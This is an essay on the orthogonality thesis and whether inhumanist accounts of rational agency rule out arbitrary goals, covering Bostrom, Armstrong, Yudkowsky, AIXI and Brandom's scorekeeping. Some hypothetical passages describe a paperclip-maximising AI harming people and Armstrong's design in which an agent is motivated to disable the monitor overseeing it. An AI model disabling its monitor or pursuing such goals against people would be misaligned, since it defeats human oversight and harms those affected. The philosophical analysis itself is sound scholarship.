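# Does rational agency rule out arbitrary goals? Inhumanism and the orthogonality thesis

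## The dispute and the concepts it rests on

The orthogonality thesis in artificial intelligence is the claim that an agent, whether it is stupid or brilliant, could in principle have more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated it in 2012, and it matters to AI safety because, if it is true, a very intelligent machine need not have good aims. Inhumanism is a recent philosophical position whose main proponent is Reza Negarestani. Inhumanists hold that being human, in the sense that matters, means being a rational agent, and that a rational agent has to keep revising its picture of itself, including its aims. The two positions seem to conflict, because if reason requires an agent to correct its aims, it is hard to see how a supremely intelligent agent could keep a pointless one.

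The usual test case is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It plans better than any human, can discuss ethics fluently, and can predict a moral philosopher's next objection. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave two similar examples of goals, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating decimal places of pi for ever. He thought it would be easier to give a machine a goal like these than a human-like set of values.

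In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a machine that wants paperclips with people who are paid to make them. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we made, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. We would ask how many paperclips a given plan would yield and look for plans that yield more, and we would remember to grow food in the meantime. Yudkowsky claims that this planning is no harder for a machine that wants the paperclips directly. He adds that the claim could be false if a machine could go on wanting paperclips only because some defect kept it from noticing how pointless they are. The defect would then limit the machine's intelligence, and a planner working for pay would outdo it.

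Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that the paperclip machine could exist. An inhumanist would answer that it would not be a rational agent in the full sense. Both could be right, because the machine could exist without counting as fully rational, and Yudkowsky gives little weight to the label. A system powerful enough to build Dyson spheres (vast structures that capture the energy of a star) would be just as powerful whatever philosophers decided to call "intelligent" or "reasonable". So the inhumanist answer threatens the orthogonality thesis only if the missing rationality would affect what the machine could do or whether anyone could build it.

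### The parties

Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong both defended the thesis while at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Yudkowsky is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Their interest in it is practical, since anyone building an AI would like to know whether decency comes with intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks people could build a nice AI but could also botch the attempt, and that a botched AI would not decide to be nice of its own accord. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong points out that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the explosion because people will die, and asks whether an extremely clever bomb would behave any differently.

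Negarestani grew up in Shiraz, studied systems engineering and first became known for *Cyclonopedia*, a book that is part horror fiction and part philosophy. His later work draws on Kant and Hegel, and on the American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, who explain thought through the social practice of giving and asking for reasons. Ray Brassier and Peter Wolfendale work along similar lines. Wolfendale (2018) uses the term "rationalist inhumanism" in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*. Others use "neorationalism". Wolfendale takes up that label in the *Introduction* to the essay collection *The Revenge of Reason* (2025), but notes that none of the three ever chose it.

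In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, Negarestani (2014) treats being human as a commitment that one undertakes. Whoever undertakes it has to work out what else it commits them to, even if the result looks nothing like the human being they had in mind at the start. Inhumanism is therefore not hostile to human beings, despite its name. It also allows that machines could reason. On Wolfendale's account, reason depends on a shared system of language and technology that happened to develop in one animal species and could take hold in quite different bodies. Georgie Newson's *Artificial reason* (2026), a review of *The Revenge of Reason*, explains that an artificial general intelligence could therefore be as autonomous as any human. Autonomy here means the ability to set one's own goals. Wolfendale counts current AI systems as intelligent but not autonomous, because their designers set their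 goals for them. The same would presumably be true of the paperclip machine, which is very good at solving a problem it did not choose.

Inhumanists define themselves against Nick Land, the most notorious of the accelerationists, a loose group of writers who wanted to speed up capitalism or technology rather than restrain them. But O'Sullivan, in *Accelerationism, Prometheanism and Mythotechnesis*, describes both Negarestani and Brassier as thinkers whom Land inspired. In *Engineering the World, Crafting the Mind*, an interview with Fabio Gironi, Negarestani ranks Land among the greatest living writers of English but dismisses Land's ideas as social Darwinism combined with a stale theory of cybernetics. Negarestani makes the main charge in *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a polemic on the site Triple Ampersand, which argues that Land substitutes selection for argument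 by assuming that whatever survives deserves to survive.

### Is and ought, norms and regularities

Urbanomic's *Artificial Will* rejects both camps, but observes that they both accept the distinction between *is* and *ought*. According to this distinction, facts about how things are cannot by themselves establish how things ought to be. The point goes back to David Hume, who noticed that moral writers move from *is* to *ought* without explaining the step. From the fact that the sun is shining, someone can infer that it is warmer outdoors. To conclude "I ought to go outside", they need a further premise, such as that being warm is better than being cold, and that premise already contains an *ought*.

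Yudkowsky uses this to support the orthogonality thesis. Words like "better" and "should" rank outcomes, and Yudkowsky writes the ranking as <V, so that "it is better to go out than to stay in" becomes "staying in <V going out". Many questions do not involve <V, and Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip machine needs only two of them, "How many paperclips will there be if I follow this plan?" and "Which plan would lead to a large number of paperclips?". When it takes a person apart for raw material, it makes no judgment about the worth of human life, because it never computes <V.

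Negarestani draws a quite different conclusion from the same distinction. In *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II* (2014), an *ought* is something that people bring about when they explicitly acknowledge a norm that was implicit in a shared practice, and so make it binding on themselves. A norm is a standard by which a claim or an act can be correct or incorrect, whereas a regularity is just a pattern in what happens. If everyone in a room says that seven and five make thirteen, their agreement is a regularity, but they are all wrong. Negarestani makes rationality depend on this difference, because a rational being acknowledges a law, while a falling stone only conforms to one.

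The complaint against Land is essentially the same. Survival is an outcome, and it doesn't establish that an argument is valid, because validity depends on criteria that other people can check. In the Triple Ampersand polemic, Negarestani adds that even cheating presupposes such criteria, since without rules nobody could tell a cheat from a winner.

It follows, for an inhumanist, that *oughts* come in well before ethics does. Wolfendale credits Kant with the decisive move, which was to go from Descartes's question of what it is for a mind to represent the world to the question of what it is for a mind to be responsible for representing it correctly. Everyone agrees that the machine may be wrong when it estimates, for example, that a factory will make nine million paperclips a day. The inhumanist asks whether the machine is answerable for the error, as an engineer who signed off the figure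 would be, or is only a mechanism that gave a bad reading. Yudkowsky can set this question aside, because a planner needs accurate estimates, and accuracy does not obviously require answerability. It is much less obvious whether a system could be highly accurate on every subject without being answerable for anything, and the inhumanist case depends heavily on the answer.

### Goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it leads to something else. For the paperclip machine, acquiring steel and electricity, learning physics, and being pleasant to people while that helps are all instrumental goals. Revising such goals is easy to explain. If the machine learns that aluminium is cheaper than steel, it will switch to aluminium. It will have corrected itself, but only to serve its final goal of making paperclips. The inhumanist position requires that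 reason can revise the final goal too.

Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, a definition that leaves out final goals. He avoids the word "rationality" because philosophers often use it to mean more than this, and he illustrates the difference with an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man might still be a superb planner, able to schedule all his operations for Tuesdays.

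The two sides also may not mean the same thing by "goal". Armstrong says, informally, that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, then ice cream is among its goals. A goal in this sense is a regularity in what the agent brings about. Newson reports that for Wolfendale, an autonomous being represents how the world ought to be and decides what to do about it, while a system without autonomy has goals only by analogy, its "goal" being a name for what it does. The paperclip machine therefore has a final goal by Armstrong's test but may have none by Wolfendale's, in which case there is nothing in it for reason to correct. This saves inhumanism from the counterexample, but the defence is limited because the machine still makes paperclips.

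### Reasons, motives and Hume

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. It can mean a consideration that justifies an act by counting in favour of it, or a motive that gets somebody to act. Often the same consideration both justifies and motivates. But when a man gives money to a flood appeal to impress his neighbours, his motive is different from what justifies the gift, which is the victims' need. A justification can also fail to get somebody to act, as when a smoker who can recite every good reason to stop lights another cigarette.

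The paperclip machine is like that smoker, but without the regret. It can list the considerations against melting down a hospital for its metal, in better order than most people could, but none of them affects what it does. Yudkowsky insists that this shows nothing about whether the considerations are good ones, because the machine does not assess what is justified. He therefore denies that the orthogonality thesis implies moral relativism. The thesis describes which minds are possible and leaves open which aims are worth having. Conversely, a proof that making paperclips is unjustified would not by itself let anyone predict what the machine will do.

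According to the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs alone never move anyone to act; some desire is always needed. A driver who believes that the bridge ahead has collapsed will brake, but only because she wants to stay alive. Her belief guides how she acts on that desire. This theory is separate from the *is/ought* distinction, although both go back to Hume. The distinction concerns which conclusions follow from which premises, while the theory concerns what makes people act. A follower of Kant can accept the distinction and still hold that judging that one ought to do something can move one to do it.

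Bostrom uses Hume's theory to block an objection. Someone might argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to have true beliefs about what is good, and that those beliefs would then change what it wants. If Hume was right, the beliefs alone would not do this. But Bostrom does not want the orthogonality thesis to depend on Hume's theory, and he describes three ways it could survive even if some beliefs do motivate unaided. The machine might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation from such beliefs. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring beliefs of that kind. Or its workings might be so alien that nothing in them corresponds to beliefs and desires as we know them. An inhumanist has most to say about the second possibility, because it assumes that a mind could master everything else without acquiring normative thought.

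### Three separate questions

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from running together three questions:

- Do norms bind rational agents?
- Do those norms rule out any final goals?
- Do agents act on the norms they recognise?

Inhumanists hold that norms bind every rational agent, but this alone does not rule out arbitrary goals. Suppose these norms include the rules against contradicting oneself, ignoring evidence, and willing an end while refusing the means. The paperclip machine can obey all of them, because they govern how it reasons about making paperclips, not whether paperclips are worth making. The rules of chess similarly bind both a player who is trying to win and a father who is trying to lose to his daughter. A norm can exclude a final goal only if it concerns ends. A duty to keep one's ends open to criticism does concern them, but an agent might examine its ends carefully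 and still find paperclips among them.

Wolfendale has proposed a stronger norm. As Newson presents the argument, the only thing that necessarily matters is that something must matter, and Wolfendale infers from this that every autonomous being should care about its own freedom and that of others, whatever else it wants. This norm would rule out turning the universe into paperclips. Newson objects that autonomous beings would then have a fixed final goal, the endless revision of goals, which they are not free to give up. She also suspects that "freedom" has become a new name for what older theories called the good. Whether or not her objection succeeds, the norm about freedom does not follow merely from the claim that norms bind rational agents.

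Even if a norm of this kind is binding and forbids the paperclip goal, the machine might not stop, because the inhumanists themselves distinguish norms from regularities. Negarestani contrasts the *ought* with the dictate of a natural law, and part of the contrast is that agents can break norms. A norm that nobody could break would be a regularity. So an agent can be subject to a norm and not comply with it. Many people, for example, sincerely agree that they ought to give more to charity and then do not.

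An inhumanist can reply that acknowledging a norm takes more than being able to state it. Negarestani describes acknowledgment as actively treating the norm as binding and working to revise it, so perhaps a machine that recites moral norms and ignores them has never acknowledged any. This definition is reasonable, but it means that only machines that already let norms guide their conduct acknowledge them. The inhumanist would still have to show that every sufficiently intelligent machine would let norms guide its conduct.

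## What the orthogonality thesis says and what would refute it

Whether showing that would refute the orthogonality thesis depends on what the thesis claims. Bostrom presents it with a graph that has intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents an agent that could exist in principle. He writes that agents "can freely vary" along both axes, so an agent whose final goal is to count grains of sand could be less intelligent than a dog or more intelligent than all humans combined. The graph is only a metaphor, because goals have no natural order and, as the forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* points out, it is hard to say what the second axis would measure.

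Bostrom argues that intelligence, in his instrumental sense, includes the search for good plans, and that such a search can serve any goal. For example, a program that plans delivery routes can minimise fuel, time or left turns, whichever its owner chooses, and it needs no new skill to switch.

He writes "more or less" to allow for exceptions. Complex goals take up memory, so a very simple system might be unable to hold them. A goal must also affect an agent's decisions to count as its goal, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A line about world peace in a file that a program never reads is not one of the program's goals. Finally, a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. The first two exceptions concern agents that are too simple for their goals, so only the third applies to the highly intelligent agents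 that the dispute with the inhumanists is about.

Armstrong says more bluntly that the thesis, taken literally, is false. His counterexample is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true sentence that a given system of reasoning cannot prove, so the statement the agent had to prove would change each time it improved. Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, along with cripplingly complex goals, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. He also does not try to show that agents can "freely vary", in the sense of moving from one combination of intelligence and goals to another. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. These include the paperclip goal, which is simple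 to state and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

### If beliefs can motivate

Bostrom has three fallback positions in case Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. These positions are not equally strong. Suppose first that the machine believes it ought to spare the hospital, and that this belief gives it some motivation to do so. Its desire for paperclips could still be stronger. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog post that assesses all three positions, says a staunch moral realist (someone who thinks there are moral facts to discover) would probably answer that the moral beliefs would be overwhelming. But that is a much stronger claim than that moral beliefs motivate. Its defenders have to explain why people so often believe they ought to do something, feel some motivation to do it, and do something else.

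The machine might also become highly intelligent without ever acquiring motivating beliefs. The blog post compares this with an argument by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who held that natural selection rewards behaviour that helps an organism survive, whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. A machine might likewise get what it wants without believing the truth about everything. Its designers would presumably want it to have true beliefs, and it could hardly manage without true beliefs about steel or electricity, but the only ones Bostrom needs it to lack are moral. The machine does have to predict people, who act on moral beliefs, so it needs to know a great deal about what they think is right. But it could treat all of this as psychology. One can believe that surgeons think it wrong to take organs from healthy patients without believing that anything is wrong. An inhumanist would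 have to show that nobody can understand moral judgments well without making some.

The last position is that the machine might have nothing that corresponds to human beliefs and desires. The blog post's author finds this hard to imagine, partly because it is unclear what would count as corresponding. If any stored information that guides action counts as a belief, every planner has beliefs and this position is useless. A much stricter standard makes the position available, but it is equally unclear what such a machine would be like. Bostrom's argument does not depend on this position, because any one of the three would be enough.

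### Setting rationality aside

Parfit's man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference is a harder case than he first appears. Parfit calls his indifference a bare fact, so it doesn't depend on a mistaken belief, such as that pain hurts less on Tuesdays. When Tuesday arrives, the man minds his agony as much as anyone would, and on the operating table he will hate what he arranged for himself. Bostrom thinks he could be a superb planner even if he is irrational, but he would be one only by the preferences he has while planning. The paperclip machine is in one way less odd than this man, since what it wants doesn't change from day to day.

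Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, a machine could be superb at planning yet lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them fully. He therefore doesn't need to dispute Parfit's view. Economists also set such questions aside. Many philosophers would call someone irrational for wanting above all to count blades of grass, but an economist would ask only whether that person had consistent preferences and acted on them.

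This gives Bostrom a claim that he can defend without settling what reason requires. It also keeps attention on what a machine would do, which is what the people it might affect would want to know. But it weakens the thesis considerably, because a Kantian, Parfit or Negarestani can now accept it and still say that no fully rational agent would devote itself to paperclips. The thesis also risks being trivial if "intelligence" just means skill at reaching whatever goals one has, since such a skill can obviously serve any goal. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that the standard argument for AI risk relies on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". Häggström (2021) rejects this charge in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

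The thesis still makes a substantive claim, because it is a real question whether an agent could acquire all the skills that Bostrom counts as intelligence while lacking the rest of what philosophers call reason. Yudkowsky says he means the thesis to be true in practice, not by definition. He would count it as evidence against the thesis if an agent could easily work out how to make paperclips but found it peculiarly difficult to ensure that it would keep wanting them, and if the same difficulty arose for every goal except kindness to all sapient life.

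### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong's paper is the most detailed argument for the thesis. In a draft he posted on a forum, he said he was writing mainly for philosophers, and that the paper would succeed if people who expect a clever AI to discover the right morality then had to argue for this instead of assuming it. He argues first that superintelligent agents with arbitrary goals can exist, then that people who could build a human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals, and finally that the same holds for superhuman AI.

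The first step relies on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI works in cycles. It acts, receives an observation and a number called the reward, and acts again. It doesn't know what world it is in, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. Simpler worlds get more weight, and each extra bit in the shortest program that produces a world halves that world's weight. As observations come in, worlds that predicted them badly lose weight. AIXI then chooses the course of action that promises the most reward on average over all these worlds. A related formula measures how intelligent any agent π is:

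Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum runs over every computable world ν. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for that world, and V(π, ν) is the total reward the agent can expect there. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no agent can score higher than AIXI on this measure.

Suppose an agent's reward is the number of paperclips a camera counts. If the camera counted rescued children instead, nothing else in the agent's design would have to change. Armstrong concludes that the orthogonality thesis seems to be true, at least for purely theoretical agents.

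His description of AIXI as more successful than any other agent, up to a finite constant, is too generous. AIXI does best on average over all computable worlds, but it could still do badly in ours. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by such an agent, because an agent that starts out knowing something about Earth would drive better. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter proved only a weak kind of optimality, namely that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every world and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015) then showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every possible way of behaving passes this test.

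They also showed that AIXI's performance depends heavily on the weights it starts with. If it starts with a strong belief that any departure from a certain routine will bring zero reward forever, it will stick to the routine as long as the rewards are reasonably good, and never find out that the belief is false. Such an agent can score close to the minimum on the intelligence measure when the measure uses different weights. This counts against AIXI as a model of supreme intelligence, but it doesn't help the opponents of orthogonality much. They need a reason why paperclips should be harder to pursue than rescued children, and bad starting weights can make AIXI perform badly whichever of the two it is rewarded for.

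A more awkward problem is that AIXI pursues reward rather than paperclips, so a photograph of paperclips in front of its camera would do just as well. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AIXI-tl, a computable variant whose goals can only be direct functions of its sensory data. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function and prove that a best policy exists for each. But these functions still assign utility to histories of the agent's actions and perceptions, so even the extended agent values the world only as it appears in its experience.

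AIXI also cannot exist, because no computer could carry out its calculation. For the same reason, it does not appear in any of the worlds it considers, and Genewein and colleagues note that it therefore cannot think of itself as part of its environment. This omission is serious for an inhumanist, because an agent that cannot represent itself cannot ask whether its goal is worth having. Yudkowsky grants that the simplest formulas of this kind leave open whether self-reflection might undo orthogonality, but he answers that researchers have also described agents that reflect on themselves, keep their preferences, and accept any utility function. As of early 2017, the computing time these agents needed grew roughly as an exponential of an exponential.

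To get from impossible agents to possible ones, Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like being that wants paperclips and sets out to design the best paperclip-maker that could exist in our universe. If it succeeds, the machine it designs can exist. But someone who thinks no such machine is possible will say the being would fail. The argument therefore depends on Armstrong's list of things such a person must believe. One of them is that a rich human society with a powerful motive to make paperclips could not do so. That is very hard to believe, because a society under threat of destruction would make a great many. The obvious reply is that the society's final goal would be to survive, not to make paperclips.

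Armstrong takes up this reply in his second step, which concerns AI that people could actually build. He imagines a program made of an agent of human ability that values its own survival above everything, and a simple monitor that counts paperclips and punishes the agent when there are too few. The program as a whole makes paperclips because the agent works under threat. By Armstrong's loose test for having a goal, paperclips are the program's goal, though presumably not by Wolfendale's. The design also has a practical weakness, since the agent has every reason to disable the monitor. Armstrong suggests that the agent might come to share the monitor's goal, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors, but the design doesn't guarantee this.

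Armstrong's other arguments for this step are less contrived. People have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and if engineers can copy human intelligence, they can presumably copy any of these motives. Making such a copy pursue paperclips would take what he calls surgery on the goals, which he admits is more speculative. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, adds some support from reinforcement learning, in which engineers train a system by rewarding it for certain results. Systems can learn to excel at almost any reward, provided the rewards are not too rare, and some have learned to move in circles indefinitely because a video game gave them points for it. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex problems in the real world. In his draft, Armstrong said that we could build human-level AI "with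 any goal". In the published version he writes instead of an extremely broad spectrum of goals, and concedes that the argument does not prove the thesis for agents we could build.

In the third step, Armstrong distinguishes two ways in which the thesis could fail for superhuman AI. According to *convergence*, every superintelligence that humans design would end up with one of a few goals. According to *incompleteness*, there are large categories of goals that no such superintelligence could have. He argues well against convergence. Designers would do all they could to keep their machine from drifting away from their own goal, since a machine with other goals would serve it badly. Convergence would have to happen despite their efforts. But he admits that this argument works less well against incompleteness, which would be enough to refute the thesis.

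Armstrong's best argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, and does so accurately. Anyone with an oracle could connect it to a human-level AI that wanted paperclips. That AI would ask which of its options would lead to the most paperclips and take that option, so the combined system would be a superintelligent paperclip-maker. An opponent can reply that nobody will manage to build an oracle. Armstrong points out, however, that any superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions. The opponent must therefore hold that a superintelligence can make these predictions while it pursues certain goals but would lose the ability if its goals changed. That sounds bizarre, but an inhumanist would have to find some such connection between prediction and goals. If accurate prediction required an agent to answer for its claims, and answering for its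 claims required it to answer for its ends as well, then no one could separate its predictions from its ends and use them to make paperclips.

### Possible and likely

Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible and does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. Even if nearly all pairings of intelligence and goals can exist, that doesn't tell us what goals the AI systems people build will probably have. The likelihood version of the thesis is the further claim that those systems are likely to have arbitrary goals.

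*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses many people who worry about AI of sliding from one version of the thesis to the other. It also separates two claims about likelihood. The modest one is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and the extreme one is that an agent's intelligence tells us almost nothing about its goals. In a small online poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. The post's author admits that respondents might have misread the question, and in a differently worded poll 10 of 13 people chose answers about theoretical possibility. Still, Bostrom's own remark that simple goals would be easier to install than human-like ones is enough to rule out the extreme claim, because it implies that goals will not be spread evenly. The simple goals it favours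 are not reassuring, however.

Several recent objections to the thesis are objections only to the likelihood version. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is never separate from values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be true of everything that has evolved, but it doesn't rule out building another kind of intelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) considers systems that learn a slightly wrong goal in training and pursue it in new surroundings, for example by collecting keys and ignoring the chests. It observes that no known case comes close to the kind of error that would lead to catastrophe, and that any current language model could explain why ignoring the chests is a mistake. The lack of serious cases is some evidence that they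 are unlikely. The models' explanations are weaker evidence, because the paperclip machine could explain the mistake too.

### What would refute each version

The possibility version covers only "more or less any" goal, so a few impossible goals would not refute it. An opponent has to show that a broad class of goals is impossible for highly capable agents. According to Dung, an opponent could do this by showing that an agent cannot have or learn certain abilities without having certain final goals. Suppose that no agent could learn to predict people well without coming to care about them. A machine that cared only about paperclips would then be hopeless at persuasion, trade and war, and the thesis would be false of it and of every other machine indifferent to people. Showing that caring usually comes with understanding would not be enough. Peter Railton has suggested that the capacities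 to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may develop together. Dung replies that, strictly speaking, the thesis allows for this, because Railton does not claim that they must.

It is less clear how large a handicap would refute the thesis. Yudkowsky holds that wanting paperclips adds no difficulty beyond that of making them. In the comments on his article, he suggests counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had assumed that the thesis required the efficiency gap to shrink to nothing as systems improved, and he thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence much too high even if 50% efficiency was enough. Christiano also thinks that if orthogonality fails, it is more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, partly because complex goals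 may take more work to pursue. If it failed in that way, we would be worse off than if the thesis were true.

A superintelligent paperclip-maker would refute the claim that every superintelligence is good, but it would prove only that one pairing of superintelligence and goal is possible. It would leave open whether a superintelligence could devote itself to sand grains, or to human welfare. A thousand well-behaved superintelligences would not show that a bad one is impossible. They would, however, count heavily against the likelihood version of the thesis, particularly if their builders had used different methods and had not all been trying to make them good. A strong and regular connection between how capable the systems people build are and what those systems pursue would refute the likelihood version.

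Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that fierce competition could make an intelligent agent give up its original goal. They accept that this refutes only the claim that nearly any combination of intelligence level and goal is possible in every environment, not the weaker claim that nearly any combination is possible in at least one environment.

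A norm that capable systems can break refutes neither version of the thesis. If a superintelligence can make paperclips in violation of a binding norm, then a paperclip-making superintelligence is possible. The existence of the norm also doesn't establish how many systems will comply with it. To refute the possibility version, an inhumanist must show that breaking the norm would make an agent less capable. Showing that most of the systems people build will comply would be enough to refute the likelihood version.

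## What it is to hold a commitment and answer for it

An inhumanist who wants to connect accurate prediction with answering for one's claims needs an account of what answering for a claim involves. Negarestani takes his from Sellars and Brandom. In *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, Brandom (2016) imagines a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and a person who says the same words when looking at the same things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but only the person has claimed that anything is red. Brandom asks what the person can do that the parrot can't.

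### The parrot and the observer

Responding differently to different things doesn't distinguish the person from the parrot, because almost everything does that. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees, and even a lump of iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others. Brandom finds it uninformative to say that the person understands the word "red" and the parrot doesn't, unless someone explains what that understanding consists in.

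Sellars's explanation is that a response has conceptual content only if it plays a part in giving and asking for reasons. The person who calls an apple red can conclude that it is coloured and probably ripe. She also knows that it can't be green all over, and what would count as evidence that she is wrong. Sellars called the network of relations in which claims support or exclude one another the space of reasons, and the parrot's remark has no place in it. Kublikowski (2025) writes in *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?* that the parrot "knows" when to use the word "red" but not what follows from using it.

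Brandom illustrates the point with an attic full of boxes, each with a red, yellow or green sticker. Someone clearing the attic can see that the boxes with red stickers have something in common, but not what. Then she learns that the owner wanted to throw out the red ones, keep the green ones and look again at the yellow ones. The stickers now describe the boxes, because she knows what follows from each colour.

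A better-trained parrot might say "coloured" after every "red". That would be some progress, but it is hard to say how many more such responses the bird would need to have the concept. Brandom gives no list of inferences that a person must accept in order to have a concept. She need only distinguish, however imperfectly, between inferences that belong to the concept and inferences that don't. But he adds that the observer endorses what she says and so takes on a commitment, which the parrot doesn't. Without that commitment, understanding might simply be a matter of having enough suitably connected responses.

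Brandom calls the observer's capacity sapience and distinguishes it from sentience, which is being awake and able to feel. The parrot is sentient and the thermostat is not, but neither is sapient. Descartes treated pains and thoughts as the same kind of thing because he believed nobody could be mistaken about having either. Brandom thinks this obscured the question of whether a being must be sentient to be sapient, which matters for artificial intelligence.

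### Commitment, entitlement and incompatibility

When a woman judges that a coin is copper, she commits herself to the claims that it conducts electricity and melts at 1085 °C, even if she knows neither fact. A commitment is what a claim binds the speaker to, and it depends on the concepts she used, not on what she had in mind.

A person is entitled to a claim when they have adequate reason for it. Someone who merely guesses that the coin is copper is fully committed to the claim, but would need to gain entitlement to it, by testing the metal, for example. People can also get entitlement from someone else, as when a customer repeats what a jeweller told her and refers doubters to the jeweller.

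Two claims are incompatible if commitment to either rules out entitlement to the other. For example, someone committed to the claim that a figure is square is not entitled to call it circular. People do commit themselves to incompatible claims, often without noticing, but they are then entitled to neither.

With these notions Brandom can distinguish several kinds of inference:

- Anyone committed to a sample's being pure copper is also committed to its conducting electricity.
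- Anyone entitled to say that the barometer is falling is provisionally entitled to say that a storm is coming, but could accept the reading and reserve judgment about the storm.
- Everything incompatible with Pedro's being a mammal is incompatible with his being a donkey, so his being a donkey entails his being a mammal.

All three depend on what words such as "copper" and "donkey" mean, and a person can make them without having studied any logic.

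Brandom describes conversation as a game in which every participant keeps score. In *Action, Norms, and Practical Reasoning*, he argues that the significance of a speech act is how it changes the commitments and entitlements that people attribute to others and acknowledge as their own. No score is official, and two listeners may keep different scores for the same speaker.

### The score for a bridge

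Suppose an engineer, Ruth, tells her manager that a bridge is safe, and her colleague Owen then reports a crack. The manager's score for Ruth might change as follows. Which of the last four rows applies depends on how Ruth responds to Owen.

| What happens | What Ruth is committed to | Whether she is entitled to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth says, "This bridge is safe." | The bridge is safe and can carry its normal traffic. | Yes. She inspected it last month. |
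| Owen says, "There's a crack in the main girder." | The same. | In doubt until she answers him. |
| Ruth withdraws: "Then I take it back." | Nothing about the bridge's safety. | The question no longer arises. |
| Ruth rebuts: "That's only a crack in the paint." | The bridge is safe and the girder is intact. | Yes, if her rebuttal stands up. |
| Ruth qualifies: "It's still safe for cars." | Cars can cross. Lorries are another matter. | Only if she has grounds that allow for the crack. |
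| Ruth repeats, "It's safe," and gives no reason. | The same as at the start. | No. |

When Ruth first speaks, the manager adds Ruth's claim to the score, together with what follows from it. The manager also stops treating Ruth as entitled to say anything incompatible with the claim, such as that the bridge is about to collapse. Since the manager takes Ruth to be entitled to the claim, she may repeat it herself and refer anyone who asks to Ruth. In return, Ruth must justify the claim if somebody has good reason to challenge her.

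Owen has such a reason, although his report doesn't strictly contradict Ruth's, since some cracks are harmless. But a crack in the main girder provisionally entitles people to conclude that the bridge is unsafe, which is incompatible with what Ruth said. The manager can therefore no longer rely on her word. Owen has taken on a commitment too, and he will have to say where the crack is and how he knows.

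If Ruth withdraws her claim, she also gives up whatever she believed only because of it. She can keep any belief she can support in another way, such as that the foundations are sound. To rebut Owen, she can deny that the girder is cracked, or admit the crack and deny that it matters, perhaps because that part of the girder has carried no load since a repair in the 1990s. Either way, it is then Owen's turn to answer. If she qualifies her claim, she gives up less than if she withdraws it, but she is now saying that cars can safely cross a bridge with a cracked girder. Last month's inspection is poor evidence for that because it found no crack.

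Ruth could simply repeat herself. She would then be committed to a claim she is not entitled to, and her colleagues would probably stop taking her word for things. This kind of score records what Ruth is obliged to do but does not predict whether she will do it.

### Sapience as a status

Suppose a strain gauge on the girder shows a green light whenever its readings are normal. It may well be right about the bridge more often than Ruth is. If it shows green on the day the girder fails, the engineers will conclude that it malfunctioned and replace it, but nobody will blame it for being unable to give grounds for the green light. If Ruth says on the same day that the bridge is safe, the engineers will ask what grounds she had.

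Brandom and Wolfendale both credit Kant with the idea behind this contrast, that minds differ from other things in being responsible for what they judge. Descartes had thought they differed in what they are made of. Sapience in Kant's sense is a normative status, more like being party to a contract than like having a good memory. Brandom follows Hegel in holding that such statuses are also social, created when people recognise one another, so nobody can acquire one just by claiming it.

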